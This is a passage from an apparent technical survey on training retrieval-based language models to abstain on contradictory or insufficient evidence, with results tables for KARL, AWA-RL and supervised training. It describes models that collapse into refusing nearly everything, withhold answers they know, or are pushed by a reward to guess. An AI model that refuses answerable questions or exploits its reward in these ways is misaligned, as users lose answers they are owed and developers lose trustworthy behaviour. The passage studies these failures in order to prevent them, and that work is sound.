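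Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a plain reward for right answers, under which groups containing only errors and abstentions have no effect. In the second, all questions use the changing reward. Training fails if the first stage uses only the plain reward, because the model stops abstaining entirely and there are no abstentions to reward in the second stage. The table shows the results on Natural Questions.

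| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fixed | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

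Gao and colleagues use a combined reliability score, on which a model that always abstains scores 0. KARL leads on this score for both models (51.3 to 26.0 for Qwen). Under the penalty rule with λ = 1 (last column), the fixed reward is better for Qwen. KARL clearly prevents the collapse and keeps more right answers, but some of the extra answers are wrong.

The reward encourages this because it counts a question as answerable after a single success. A model that is right 20% of the time will produce at least one right answer in 83% of groups of eight. This would be a particular problem with contradictory documents. If the evidence leaves two dates equally likely and the tester marks one as correct, eight guesses will almost always include it, so KARL would punish abstaining and teach the reader to guess. Labeling any single answer to such a question as wrong would avoid this.

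The July 2026 method by Zhang, Fan and colleagues, AWA-RL, sets the refusal reward for each question from an earlier estimate of how often the model gets it right, and then corrects it for each batch:

1. A version of the model that never refuses answers each training question, which gives an estimated success rate p. The method treats any rate below 5% as 5%.
2. The basic refusal reward is 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. Right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0.
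3. If the model refuses more often than expected across a batch, the refusal reward falls, reaching −1 if it refuses everything. If it refuses too rarely, the reward rises toward +1.

At γ = 1, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering when p is below 50%. At γ = 0.2, the break-even point falls to about 25%, which favors answering over a wider range of p. The batch correction has to act early, because once every response in a group is a refusal, they all earn the same reward, and even a reward of −1 has no effect.

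With the adjusted reward (γ = 0.2) and no earlier training on searches, the agent refused 24.6% of the questions and got 45.9% right, whereas with a fixed reward of 0.05 it refused nearly all of them. The benefit is less clear after training on example searches. The best score, measured as right minus wrong answers, was 29.9 points with an adjusted reward and 29.7 with a fixed one. The adjusted reward seems most useful when the model would otherwise collapse into refusing everything.

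### Training on written assessments of the documents

Developers can also teach abstention with examples that each specify whether to answer, which leaves no refusal reward for the model to exploit. Mishra and colleagues trained four models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 943 training and validation examples of written reasoning about retrieved documents. The model first judges whether each document supports an answer, then names the type of conflict among the documents, and finally writes a cited answer or a refusal.

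On 736 separate test examples, refusal F1 was at most 0.429 for the untrained models and at least 0.826 for the trained ones under each of three prompts. Refusing every question would have scored 0.30. The trained models correctly chose whether to answer or refuse 93–98% of the time, compared with 83% for always answering.

The written reasoning seems to matter. When Mishra and colleagues trained two of the models on nearly the same examples without it, those versions did worse on every measure under the shortest prompt, most of all on refusal precision. But the reasoning makes responses about ten times longer, and the trained models were not consistently better at finding the correct answer.

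The refusal scores may also be too high. All 128 test questions that call for refusal come from Trust-Align, an earlier resource that also supplied refusal examples for training. The 608 answerable questions come from elsewhere, so a model could have learned partly to recognize the source.

Supervised training can also produce too many refusals if the examples contain too many. Gao and colleagues tested an older method that changes the label to "I don't know" for questions a model seems unsure of, then trains on the result. After this training, Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 87.4% of Natural Questions and got only 9.3% right.

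### Which experiments used contradictory documents

Most of this evidence comes from plain factual questions or from documents that no one had chosen for their contradictions.

| Experiment | Questions and evidence |
|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues (TruthRL) | Factual questions, with and without ordinary search results |
| Gao and colleagues (KARL) | Factual questions without documents |
| Che and colleagues | Factual questions without documents |
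| Jha and colleagues | Medical multiple-choice and math questions without documents |
| Damani and colleagues | Paragraphs with some of the evidence missing, and math questions |
| Zhang, Fan and colleagues (AWA-RL) | Questions that need several Wikipedia searches |
| Mishra and colleagues | Contradictory documents, with refusal only when evidence is insufficient |

None of the experiments in the table rewarded a reader for abstaining because its documents contradicted each other. Two related methods come closer but don't do this either. *GRACE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on sets of passages that include distracting ones. *ERA* weights training examples more heavily when the documents clearly conflict with the model's memory.

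Contradictory documents could make a collapse more likely. Suppose a reader is right on 80% of the questions that have a single right answer. The rest of the training set consists of contradictions that the evidence doesn't settle, where any single answer counts as wrong. Answering everything then loses points overall once contradictions make up more than 37.5% of the set at λ = 1, or just over 6% at λ = 3. If the training set had as many contradictions as most tests do, it would therefore meet the first condition for collapse, even with a good reader.

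### What to log during training

A developer can't detect the collapse from average reward, so they need to record other figures. The collapse took at most ten steps in the experiments by Che and colleagues, so the developer needs to check those figures at nearly every step early in training.

- *Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, as separate shares.* A rising reward is a warning sign if wrong answers are disappearing but right ones are too.
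- *The reward for answering everything*, measured before training. If it is negative, the first condition for collapse holds, and the developer can lower the penalty or add easier questions.
- *Coverage on a fixed set of questions that the model knew before training.* For a reader, this set should include questions with agreeing documents and questions where the evidence settles a disagreement.
- *Accuracy on the same set when the model has to answer.* If it stays high while coverage falls, the model is withholding answers that it still knows.
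- *The makeup of the response groups.* Many groups with only wrong answers and abstentions are an early warning. Groups with only abstentions teach nothing, and if a model answers 0.1% of the time, 99.2% of its groups of eight will be of this kind.
- *The reward's push and the anchor's pull, measured separately.* If both approach zero while coverage is low, further training is unlikely to help soon.
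- *False and missed refusal rates for each type of contradiction.* These would expose a reader that is learning to refuse at any disagreement.
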